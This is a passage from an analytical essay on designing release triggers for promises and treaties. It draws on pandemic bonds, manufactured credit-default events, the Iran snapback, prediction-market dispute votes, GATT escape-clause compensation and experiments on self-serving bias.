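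In the most serious attack, the power sets off the trigger itself without altering any definition. It sends its own army to the border, the neighbour sends reinforcements in reply, and the count passes 40,000. The community could demand an exclusion that applies if the power has moved more than 5,000 of its own soldiers there in the previous sixty days. That would block the obvious provocation, but the exclusion would need its own variable, threshold, data source and measurer, and the power might provoke its neighbour in some other way.

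### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a carefully measured trigger can delay help. In July 2017 the Bank sold bonds and arranged swaps, a form of insurance contract, which together could provide up to $425 million. It promised to repay its bondholders in full unless an epidemic met certain conditions. Such an epidemic would release the Bank from repaying part of the money, which it could then send to poor countries.

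World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives six conditions for a coronavirus:

1. The total number of cases had reached 250.
2. At least 250 people had died in countries that belong to the Bank's two main lending arms.
3. At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
4. Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
5. More than one country had recorded at least 20 deaths.
6. The number of cases in the eligible countries was growing exponentially.

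AIR Worldwide, an independent calculation agent, tested the last condition with data from the World Health Organization. Even professionals disagreed about the calculation. According to the Gulf Times, one asset manager calculated that bondholders would lose money, while another thought that growth was still too slow. According to Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*, AIR reported on 9 April 2020, the first possible date, that the outbreak had not met the conditions. Eight days later, AIR reported that the outbreak had met them all. The growth condition had first held on 31 March, but AIR needed another week of data to confirm it. The Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April and finished transferring it by 30 September.

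By one measure the money came early, because the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the last condition. But Euromoney criticized the trigger for relying on reporting by the poorest countries. A country that tests few people reports few cases, so a trigger based on reported cases may respond most slowly where health services are weakest. The twelve-week condition also ruled out an early payment, even if the data were good.

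Adding conditions to a trigger makes false alarms less likely to meet it but real emergencies harder to prove. If a real emergency has a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, it has only a 53% chance of meeting all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A false alarm with a 30% chance of meeting each condition would meet all six less than once in a thousand times. Requiring any two of three such conditions instead would catch about 97% of real emergencies but also about 22% of false alarms. In practice, conditions tend to occur together, which makes these differences smaller. Still, a community that fears opportunistic release will want a longer list of conditions than a power that fears an invasion.

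The same facility also had a cash window, which a steering body controlled. It paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. The bonds paid nothing for Ebola in 2019. Human judgment was faster than a formula in this case, but the steering body's voting members were donors with no evident reason to invent an epidemic. The power in the settlement example would have an interest in the outcome, because it would be judging whether it could have somebody else's trucks.

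GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the bond's complex conditions and cites Peruvian and Mexican earthquake bonds as successes. An earthquake is an unusually good trigger because instruments record it at once and no government can stage one. Armies are harder to measure, partly because they try to avoid detection. Donors also did reasonably well out of the pandemic bonds, paying $107.2 million in premiums for a payout of almost twice that. Even so, the World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

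### Defaults that somebody arranged

A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. The seller of the swap pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a missed interest payment. Few events are easier to verify than a missed payment, but the buyer profits from the default and may be able to persuade the borrower to default deliberately.

Codere, a Spanish gambling company, was trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt in 2013. GSO, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, owned credit default swaps on this debt and offered Codere a loan. According to *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2*, an article by the law firm Kramer Levin, GSO reportedly required Codere to delay an interest payment until after the grace period expired.

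The swap market already had determinations committees, run by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade group, to decide whether a credit event had occurred. In September 2013, the committee found that Codere had failed to pay (ISDA, *Codere Finance (Luxembourg) S.A. Failure to Pay Credit Event*, 2013). Codere was in real financial difficulty, so the result was at least related to the risk that the swaps insured.

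Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, was in less trouble. A lawsuit reported by IFR, a financial news service, alleged that GSO had offered the company a loan well below market rates if it defaulted on an existing bond. As an article on Mondaq explains, a Hovnanian subsidiary agreed to hold $26 million of the company's notes, and the terms of new notes barred Hovnanian from paying the subsidiary $1.04 million of interest in May 2018. Missing that payment would let GSO collect on its swaps. GSO settled with its main opponent that month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before a credit event occurred.

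ISDA's board had already warned on 11 April 2018 that such defaults could damage the market if the payments did not reflect the borrower's creditworthiness, as K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports. In March 2019 ISDA proposed rules against what it called narrowly tailored credit events, which Quinn Emanuel's *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019) describes. The proposal would disregard a missed payment that neither resulted from nor caused a decline in the company's finances. This would close the loophole by requiring the committee to judge whether the missed payment was linked to such a decline, which is harder than checking whether the money arrived.

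Even an apparently formal event can be judged in two ways. When the Spanish company Abengoa sought protection from its creditors, a committee ruled that this was a bankruptcy event for some swaps on the company but not for others, according to GlobalCapital's *Schrödinger's credit event*.

According to Mondaq's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian*, an expert for GSO argued that arranged defaults do not threaten the market because traders had known about the practice since Codere and could price in the risk. That may be true for a dealer who sells swaps on hundreds of companies, but the community gives up its land once and cannot spread the risk. The power could arrange for the draft trigger to be met by quietly lending its neighbour money on condition that the neighbour hold this year's army exercise near the border.

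Prices are open to the same tactic, even when a computer reads them. Polymarket offers bets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* reports a study by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, who found unusually large bitcoin orders in the last seconds before some bets settled. In the periods they considered probably manipulated, 821 accounts made $8.2 million. The researchers did not prove intent, or show that the people who placed the orders also held the winning bets. Polymarket now uses a price averaged over 30 or 60 seconds, so a manipulator must move the market for longer. The ten-day condition in the settlement works similarly.

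### The Iran snapback

In 2015 six powers agreed to relieve Iran of United Nations sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. They also wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed new ones in the Security Council. The negotiators therefore arranged for a veto to bring sanctions back instead of blocking them.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains the procedure, which diplomats call snapback. A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" first takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it and can refer it higher. If the dispute remains unresolved, the participant notifies the Security Council. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the relief from sanctions. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, and if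 it is not adopted, the old sanctions return automatically.

Snapback's deadline and consequence are precise, but its trigger, "significant non-performance", is not. The agreement limited enrichment to 3.67%, and Iran later reached 60%. The negotiators could have tied snapback to an enrichment level confirmed by international inspectors. They instead let a participant act on its own view of Iran's conduct, which makes the mechanism closer to a self-judging clause with a deadline. In the E3's notification (2025), France, Germany and Britain wrote that they "believe Iran to be in significant non-performance".

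The main disputes were about who could invoke snapback. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and tried to invoke snapback in August 2020. It argued that the Security Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Most other Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and disregarded the attempt.

When the three European states gave notice on 28 August 2025, they had better evidence and clearer standing. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. But the Iranian Foreign Ministry called the notice void, saying the three had themselves broken the agreement, and Russia objected that they had skipped steps in the dispute procedure. Iran's argument resembles the rule in Article 62 that a state may not rely on a change it caused by its own breach. The parties had appointed nobody to decide whether that rule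 applied.

On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a proposal for a six-month postponement also failed a week later, by four votes to nine with two abstentions. The United Nations Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September. The reversed veto prevented Russia and China from blocking the mechanism, but the Council's members could not agree on whether it had ever been activated. In 2026 Russia and China still maintained that nobody had validly done so.

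A settlement trigger can avoid part of this problem by specifying who may invoke it and what disqualifies them. If the third-country analysts had to start the ninety-day period themselves, the power would not need standing.

### Votes on facts

Prediction markets test fixed triggers on a much larger scale. Each Polymarket contract specifies an event, a deadline and usually a source, and traders win or lose money depending on whether the event occurs. A participant proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects in time, the answer stands. After repeated challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. Their votes count in proportion to their tokens, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

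A clear trigger usually settles a contract's outcome. Only 0.2% of Polymarket contracts reach a vote, according to a company spokeswoman cited in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied arose simply because somebody had proposed an answer too soon.

In March 2025, however, about $7 million depended on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April. Liu and colleagues say that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement, but the voters settled the contract as "Yes". ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, carried a report that a single holder had cast five million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts.

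That July, traders disputed whether President Zelensky of Ukraine had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports a trading volume of $242 million and says the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" after nine days of disputes. This was consistent with the voters' decision in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. In December, the trigger was something Polymarket itself had done. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), the company had opened its American site to a few testers, and the token holders voted on whether this made it "live".

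The voters may also have bet on the outcome. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the year to about May 2026, carried by Mint, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The ten largest holders usually cast more than half the votes. This does not prove that the large voter in the minerals dispute had bet on it, and a spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. One voter defended betting on the disputes he helped decide, saying that in his experience people without a stake spent at most five minutes on the evidence.

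His defence has some force, since a careful judge needs a reason to do the work, but it shows only that somebody must pay the judge. Liu and colleagues point out that a final vote defines the correct answer, so no independent check exists if someone controls the vote. Once the truth is clear, a manipulator can buy the losing side for almost nothing and then vote to make it win. They propose that voters stake money, which they lose if a second reviewer finds them wrong, and that the amount needed to control a vote be at least as large as the possible gain.

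Polymarket also revises its rules after betting has begun. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 official clarifications, most of them issued after the formal request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. A clarification can prevent a dispute, but whoever writes it may decide who wins. In October 2026 Polymarket began trials of a system that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A choice of sources should help settle bets on prices and scores, but would do little for questions of interpretation, such as whether an outfit counts as a suit.

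### What no list covers

Even a perfectly drafted trigger covers only the events its drafters imagined. Suppose the neighbour keeps its army at home and poisons the river that supplies both peoples. The power needs the community's trucks to carry clean water, but the satellite count is zero, so the draft allows the community to refuse.

Hart argues that whoever owns an asset should have "residual control" over it, the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. In the settlement, the community owns the trucks, so it should decide. This protects the community from invented emergencies, but also lets it refuse to help in a real one or charge a ruinous price. The power may also take the trucks anyway and call the draft obsolete.

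A sunset, a date on which the promise ends, limits how long an old list can stay in force. If an unforeseen danger has a 2% chance of arising each year, a ten-year promise has about an 18% chance of facing one, and a fifty-year promise about 64%. But a sunset ends the community's protection whether or not anything has changed, and it can rush the parties. The resolution behind the Iran agreement was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and snapback would have expired with it. The Europeans gave notice seven weeks before the expiry date, partly so that the process would finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

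Scheduled reviews avoid that problem. The parties could meet every five years to add poisoned rivers to the list and remove dangers that no longer matter. The old list should remain in force if they fail to agree, because otherwise the power could end its promise by refusing every proposal. However, a danger that arises a month after one meeting would stay off the list until the next.

An arbiter with a narrow role can deal with that case. The list would govern every danger it names, and the arbiter would hear only claims about dangers of a different kind. The power would have to prove its claim and could win at most a short loan of the assets. Liu and colleagues use a similar division for prediction markets, where anyone who thinks a vote is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a second reviewer. If the parties draft the triggers well, the arbiter may have no claims to hear for years.

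The difficulty is keeping the arbiter's role narrow. A power whose neighbour has massed only 35,000 soldiers will argue that the soldiers' new drones make this a different kind of danger. The agreement could specify in advance that its list of triggers covers any gathering of ground forces, whatever its size or equipment. That would stop the power from reopening the question after the count went against it, even if those 35,000 soldiers really were more dangerous than any army the drafters had imagined.

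## The case for putting a price on release

The parties can avoid both lists and judges by letting the promisor leave for any reason if it pays. Nobody then has to decide whether a grave threat exists, or whether a poisoned river counts as one. If the price is high enough, the power in the settlement example will pay it only when it badly needs the trucks, so its willingness to pay is evidence of the need and no other proof is required. The power can also keep its informer's report secret.

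### A penalty agreed in advance

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modeled this idea in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Two identical countries trade over many periods. In any period, each gains by raising its tariffs while the other keeps its tariffs low, but both do worse if both raise them than if neither does. Domestic firms press each government for protection, and a slump or a new foreign competitor can increase the pressure without warning. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or how much either will face later.

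Before trading begins, the countries agree on a penalty, *p*, for using an escape clause. In each period, a government compares *p* with *B*, its gain from breaking the promise in that period:

1. If *B* is less than *p*, it keeps its tariffs low.
2. If *B* is at least *p*, it raises its tariffs, pays the penalty and returns to the agreement in the next period. The other country does not retaliate.
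3. If *B* and *p* are both above a limit, *M*, it breaks the promise without paying, and cooperation ends for good.

*M* is the penalty at which a government would be indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving it forever. It is higher for governments that care more about the future.

In the model, a government pays the penalty because the other country would otherwise stop cooperating, so no outside body has to force it to pay. An international organisation only has to report whether the payment took place. The other country does not receive the money. The penalty discourages a government under mild pressure from using the clause, and paying it signals that the government intends to resume cooperating.

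Without an escape clause, cooperation lasts only if governments value the future enough to resist the greatest temptation they will ever face. Suppose a government values a benefit in the next period at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today. It must then have

*δ* > *B*ₘₐₓ/(*G* + *B*ₘₐₓ),

where *G* is what cooperation adds in an average period. If *G* is 10 and the greatest temptation is 40, *δ* must exceed 0.8. With an escape clause, a low enough penalty can keep even less patient governments in the agreement.

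But a very low penalty makes the agreement nearly worthless, because governments use the clause all the time. If the penalty is above *M*, no government uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner see both problems in exchange-rate history. The postwar Bretton Woods system was vague about when a country could devalue its currency, and countries devalued often. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism became stricter about devaluation as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

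### Finding the penalty

In the earlier invented example, an emergency occurs in 5% of periods and mere temptation in 28.5%. Suppose the power's gain from release is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 when it is only tempted, and anything from 20 to 120 in an emergency. Let *M* be 60. The results are again percentages of all periods.

| Penalty | Opportunistic release | Wrongful holding | Permanent breakdown |
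|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 14.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | about 7.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| More than 60 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

A penalty of 40 exceeds every temptation, so it prevents release when the power is merely tempted. It also prevents release in the one-fifth of emergencies that are worth less than 40 to the power. If the values of temptations and emergencies did not overlap, a penalty between the two ranges would cause no errors. If the penalty is above 60, the power no longer pays it and instead abandons the promise in the first emergency worth more than 60. The promise then has only about a 22% chance of lasting fifty periods.

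The best penalty again depends on *k*, the relative harm of a wrongful holding. Over a hundred periods, the harm is *k* with a penalty of 40 and 14.25 with a penalty of 20, so the higher penalty is better when *k* is below 14.25. On these figures, putting a price on release results in less harm than any of the earlier arrangements, unless *k* is between about 11 and 18, when an arbiter with a threshold does somewhat better.

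The figures make the price look more effective than it is, because they assume that the power usually gains more from release in an emergency than when it is merely tempted. A price can screen out promisors that do not want release very much, but it cannot distinguish a frightened promisor from a greedy one if both want release equally.

### Other ways to make release costly

The price of release need not be money. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, studied governments that alone know how much political pressure they face. If a government may exceed its usual tariff cap in exceptional times without giving anything up, it will always claim that times are exceptional, which makes the escape clause worthless.

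One remedy is to fix exactly what a government must do if it claims release. In the model, a government under no special pressure would like a tariff of 0.05, although zero would be best for the two countries together. A tariff of about 0.17 would end trade. If a government gives its industry's profits one and a half times the normal weight, the jointly best tariff is about 0.105. If claiming exceptional times merely raises the cap to 0.105, a government under no pressure will make the claim and charge 0.05. But if it must charge exactly 0.105, it ends up slightly worse off than with no tariff, so it has no reason to lie. Similarly, the settlement could let the power take the trucks only if it also calls up 50,000 reservists. A power that expects an invasion would probably do this anyway, but it would be an expensive nuisance for one that only wants trucks.

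Bagwell and Staiger also consider a waiting period. Under WTO rules, a government that has temporarily protected an industry must wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting the same industry again. If the power borrowed the trucks for ninety days on a false alarm, it would have to manage without them for the next ninety, even if the neighbour really attacked. The waiting period restrains a power that expects to need the clause again, but not one that takes everything the first time.

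Their third remedy is a cash payment to the other side. They point out that neither GATT nor the WTO has ever required one.

### What happened to compensation

GATT's escape clause, Article XIX, came close to putting a price on release. It let a government restrict imports if unforeseen developments and its own tariff concessions had caused a rise in imports that was seriously injuring a domestic industry. Governments whose exporters suffered could withdraw equivalent concessions unless the importing country satisfied them with compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. The Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), a study by the US executive branch, notes that no provision expressly required compensation, but governments used it in practice to restore the balance of concessions.

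The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc concluded from GATT's archives that compensation was common only in the 1950s. Governments then turned to what he calls appeals to exception, justifying release by showing that their hardship was severe and not self-inflicted. Someone has to verify both claims, which again raises the question of who judges.

Pelc has a good reason for asking whether the hardship is self-inflicted. *The Bad News* (Pelc 2016) explains that the political hardship of keeping a promise may come from the promise itself, and a government may then use an exception to take back what it has just conceded. Pelc's book, *Making and Bending International Rules*, describes the right to escape as insurance against hard times. One reason to prefer exceptions to payment is that charging for release undermines this insurance, because the promisor has to pay when it is worst off.

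The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to how governments applied the clause, broadly supports Pelc's account of the decline. It counts ten cases in which governments agreed or offered compensation in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one in 1980–87. It lists 19 uses of the clause in the 1950s, so just over half involved compensation. Governments had used the clause at least 20 more times by the spring of 1965, so the share for the 1960s was at most 40%. "Only in the 1950s" is a little too strong, but compensation had almost disappeared by the 1970s.

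GATT used both payment and verification from the start. In December 1950 the United States raised its duties on women's felt hats. It compensated France and Italy, but Czechoslovakia challenged the American claim, and a GATT working party examined it. The working party thought the United States could have foreseen that hat fashions would change, but not how much this change would affect competition. It could not tell from the data whether the injury was serious, so it gave the United States the benefit of the doubt and rejected the complaint. If verification is this lenient, an appeal to exception protects the promisee little better than a good-faith review.

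Mixed motives make verification harder still. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) argues that international law expects a government to invoke an exception for a single permitted purpose, but trade policy usually results from bargains between groups. For example, an industry that wants protection may ally with environmental campaigners. The power's army and treasury could likewise support the same seizure of farmland for different reasons.

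Pelc's evidence refutes the view that compensation kept governments honest throughout GATT's history, but it does not show that a mandatory price would fail. Compensation usually accompanied tariff increases, and governments increasingly chose other restrictions, which made up 70% of actions in the 1970s. Retaliation also became more common as compensation declined, so some governments still faced a penalty, though in a different form.

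Governments had also found less demanding ways to escape their trade commitments. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping rules, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also persuaded or pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. These limits raised prices, and the exporters kept much of the extra revenue, so the promisees received a kind of payment outside the escape clause.

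In 1995 the WTO banned voluntary export limits and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. If governments had avoided Article XIX mainly because of the threat of retaliation, they should have used it more after these changes. Yet Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, observes that the new clause did not become popular. Either the threat of retaliation had not been the main deterrent, or antidumping was still easier to use.

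### Notice and consent

A long notice period also burdens a promisor that wants release, because it has to keep its promise until the period ends. Notice requirements are common. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a survey of how states design agreements, finds that the average agreement has a withdrawal provision but no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner write that arms control treaties seem never to let a state suspend its obligations temporarily.

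In the settlement example, notice screens out the wrong claims. A power that desperately needs release during a short war gets no help if it must wait a year. But if it is greedy and wants the farmland permanently, the delay costs it only about 5% of the land's value at a 5% interest rate. Long notice periods suit slow changes, such as a river that gradually dries up.

An exception for urgent cases would help an honest power, but the notice period might then rarely apply. Under Article XIX, governments were supposed to consult before they acted, except in "critical circumstances", and they used that exception in many cases.

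The parties could instead require the promisee's consent to any release. The community knows better than anyone what losing the trucks would cost it, and nobody else has to calculate a price. If the trucks are worth 100 to the power in an emergency and their absence costs the community 20, any price between 20 and 100 would leave both sides better off.

But the community may hold out for 95 while the power offers 30, and the invasion may begin before they agree. A holdout is more likely if many people have a veto. If fifty families own the trucks, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing to a reasonable offer, all fifty will agree only about 8% of the time. The agreement could limit this risk by letting the power take the trucks without consent after paying a ceiling price of, say, three times their market value.

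A dominant power may also get consent by threatening something worse. Exporters often accepted voluntary limits because the alternative was an antidumping duty. If the power offers to rent the trucks at a low price and mentions that it could close the only road to the community's market, the community's signature is weak evidence that it agreed freely.

### A deposit for the settlement

A price on release protects the community only if the power pays it. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments pay because they want the other country's future cooperation, but the community has little left to offer. The community could not rely on retaliation either, because it would be among the parties least able to use it effectively. In 1984 the chairman of GATT's Council reported a general recognition that some members could use retaliation more effectively than others. After the United States raised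 its duty on safety pins in 1957, it compensated Germany and Britain, but the WTO's list records no compensation for Japan, which was also affected, though Japan did receive compensation in a later case.

Since the power might refuse to pay afterwards, it should hand over a deposit before the community leaves. A bank in a third country, beyond the power's reach, could hold the deposit in gold and release it to the community when the power takes any assets. The bank would only need to verify that the trucks had gone, which is much easier than verifying a threat.

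The agreement should fix the price of each asset in advance, because otherwise the parties will need a judge to calculate it. Parties can agree on the right to release and still dispute the compensation. In 1982 the European Community accepted that Australia had a right to restrict imports under Article XIX, but rejected the compensation Australia offered for its restrictions on cars. The Community wanted payment for seven years of injury. Australia replied that European car imports had exceeded their earlier average in every year from 1975 to 1980.

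The price of release may be too low. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, identical countries agree on a penalty because either may have to pay it one day. The model leaves unequal parties for later research. In the settlement, only the power will pay, so it will press for a low price. *Cool Arbitrator Finds That Only Lost Trade Is "Recoverable"* (2015), a blog post on a dispute over American meat labels, argues that breaking a promise is efficient only if the victim is compensated for all the harm. WTO remedies may cover only lost exports, and some newer trade agreements let the violator pay half the value of the permitted retaliation in cash.

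The price may do little to deter a very rich power. Suppose it cares only a tenth as much about each unit of money as the power in the earlier example. Its temptations are then worth up to 400 in money, so a penalty of 40 deters only a tenth of its false claims, and opportunistic release still occurs in about 26% of periods. Deterring every false claim would take a penalty of 400, which could keep a poorer promisor from claiming release even during an invasion.

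The price must also rise with the amount taken. If the deposit is worth 40 and the community's assets are worth 500, the power can seize everything, forfeit the deposit and still gain 460. Charging more than the market value of each truck or field would prevent this, as long as the deposit could cover them all. But if the community received much more than it lost, it might have a reason to provoke an emergency, so any payment beyond its loss could go to a charity. Some assets, such as a graveyard or an old library, have no adequate price, and the agreement should exclude them from release or leave them to an arbiter.

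The power may also look for a cheaper way out of the agreement, as governments did under GATT. It could tax the trucks until their owners surrendered them, or confiscate them after a safety inspection, without formally claiming release. The agreement should set the same price for these measures as for formal release.

Even if the power never pays for release, its right to do so may affect how the community lives. Pelc argues that unconstrained flexibility discourages trade through uncertainty alone. Similarly, a farmer who expects the power to buy her out may not plant an orchard that takes ten years to bear fruit. A high price reduces this uncertainty only while the deposit lasts. If the power uses up the deposit and does not replace it, it can make the next seizure without paying.

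## How far promisors read triggers in their own favour

In the invented example, the promisor is tempted to claim release without cause in 28.5% of periods, and always gives in when it judges for itself. Both assumptions are guesses, and the choice of judge depends heavily on them. Defenders of self-judgment expect promisors to show more restraint, while critics expect them to take whatever they can get away with. Experiments can test how a personal stake affects the way people read evidence. Treaty history shows how often governments have claimed release, and on what grounds.

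### One case file, two readings

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student privately predicted the award chosen by a judge who had read the same file, with a small bonus for accuracy. The pair then had half an hour to negotiate a settlement for modest amounts of real money. Delay cost them both money, and the judge's award applied if they failed to agree.

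Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In this group, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who read the file first, the gap was only $6,936, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same evidence and the same reward for accuracy, so much of the bias must have arisen during the reading. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this research, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

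A government resembles the students who knew their roles in advance. The power in the settlement example, for instance, already wants the assets when the first report about its neighbour arrives. Knowing their roles early widened the gap between the students by about $11,600, or roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If each side contributed half of that, a similarly biased power would score every threat about 6 points too high. If release required a score of 50, the power would honestly claim it for a threat that an arbiter would score at 44. This would matter little if most false alarms scored around 20, but a great deal if many routine exercises scored in the high forties.

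The result has held up reasonably well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and obtained largely similar results. Spamann (2024) asked law students to act as advocates and gave them a legal question instead of a factual one. The students showed a bias towards their own side after 40 minutes or less with the case. Research that Spamann cites found that practising lawyers' predictions also favour their own side, but lawyers can choose their clients and may prefer cases they already believe in.

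Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named the nearby districts it considered comparable. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. A government that claims circumstances have changed similarly chooses its comparisons, such as which earlier military exercises count as normal. However, the negotiators may have chosen their lists tactically, without believing those districts were the right comparison.

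Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may partly correct this bias. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) asked some students to do so before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The settlement could therefore require the power to write out the best case against its own claim before it takes anything. But Spamann's student advocates remained biased after a simple intervention, and officials whose careers depend on the policy may be harder to correct than either group of students.

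All these experiments assigned people to one side of a dispute that had already begun, and the stakes were small. A government's bias may be smaller because it has intelligence analysts and some of its departments may lose from a false alarm. It may also be larger, if the government promotes analysts who tell it what it wants to hear. The experiments are therefore better evidence that having an interest distorts judgment than of how much it distorts a government's judgment.

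### Reading the words

Promisors can also misread what they promised. *Reference points and contractual choices* reports four experiments on how promisors interpret their contractual duties. The results supported the prediction that people read a duty more selfishly when performing it feels like a loss than when it feels like a smaller gain, even if the money is the same.

This matters for temporary release. If the power finds no grave threat before it borrows the trucks, it forgoes a gain, but once its army has used them for ninety days, the same finding means giving them up. The power may therefore interpret "grave threat" more loosely when it wants to keep the trucks than when it first wanted to take them. The community would do well to demand fresh proof for every extension.

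Parties can disagree about a trigger without being self-serving. *False Consensus Bias*, a study of contract interpretation, gave people scenarios over which courts had disagreed. They interpreted the contracts differently but believed their own interpretation was the normal one, whichever party it helped. Judges made the same mistake. The power and the community might therefore disagree about whether a cyberattack is a "threat to common security" without either twisting the words. Replacing the power with an independent arbiter removes the self-interest, but the arbiter may still be too sure of an unusual reading.

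### Belief and pretext

Good-faith review can catch a pretext but not a sincere mistake, and biased people often seem sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes experiments in which participants' links with an interested party influenced their judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

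Telling people to be fair does not remove their bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated alleged cheating for either a university or the accused student. Their roles biased their judgments even though they were told to be fair and objective. A duty of good faith requires much the same of a government.

In 2015 Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported that people who were able to take more of a partner's money were more inclined to believe the partner was corrupt. A later close replication, large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect, found no such bias. People may therefore be less willing to invent bad conduct by others than to overrate their own side of a case when the evidence is ambiguous.

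Sincere bias makes good-faith review less useful in the invented example. Suppose half of all false claims are sincere, and the tribunal stops none of these and a quarter of the rest. It then stops only an eighth of all false claims. The expected harm rises from about 21.4 + 0.1*k* to about 24.9 + 0.1*k*, where *k* is again how bad a wrongful holding is relative to an opportunistic release. Review is then better than all three alternatives (the promisor alone, an arbiter without a threshold, and a fixed trigger) only when *k* is between about 25 and 36, instead of between 21 and 71. A plausibility test could reject a sincere belief with no support, but a biased government will usually have some evidence and overrate it.

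Outsiders who study past claims usually cannot tell the sincere ones from the dishonest ones, as three well-known exits from security treaties show.

### The missile treaty

In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. According to Kulaga, the change the United States cited in its note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine was that various states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction, which it argued jeopardised its supreme interests. It also pointed to states that were developing long-range missiles.

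The evidence was mixed. North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 showed that some groups were willing to kill thousands of Americans. But the attackers used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. Congress had also made a national missile defence official policy in 1999, and President George W. Bush had called for moving beyond the treaty in May 2001. The wish to leave therefore came before the September attacks, the most dramatic event the government could cite.

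President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress. A federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether the threat justified withdrawal.

North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, fifteen years after the treaty ended. The test makes the American forecast look better, but an arbiter in 2001 would have had to decide whether a danger that might take years to arrive had already jeopardised the supreme interests of the United States, and reasonable arbiters could have disagreed.

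### North Korea and the bomb

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited American hostility, including President Bush's description of the country as part of an "axis of evil" and the possibility of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also objected to a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors it had just expelled.

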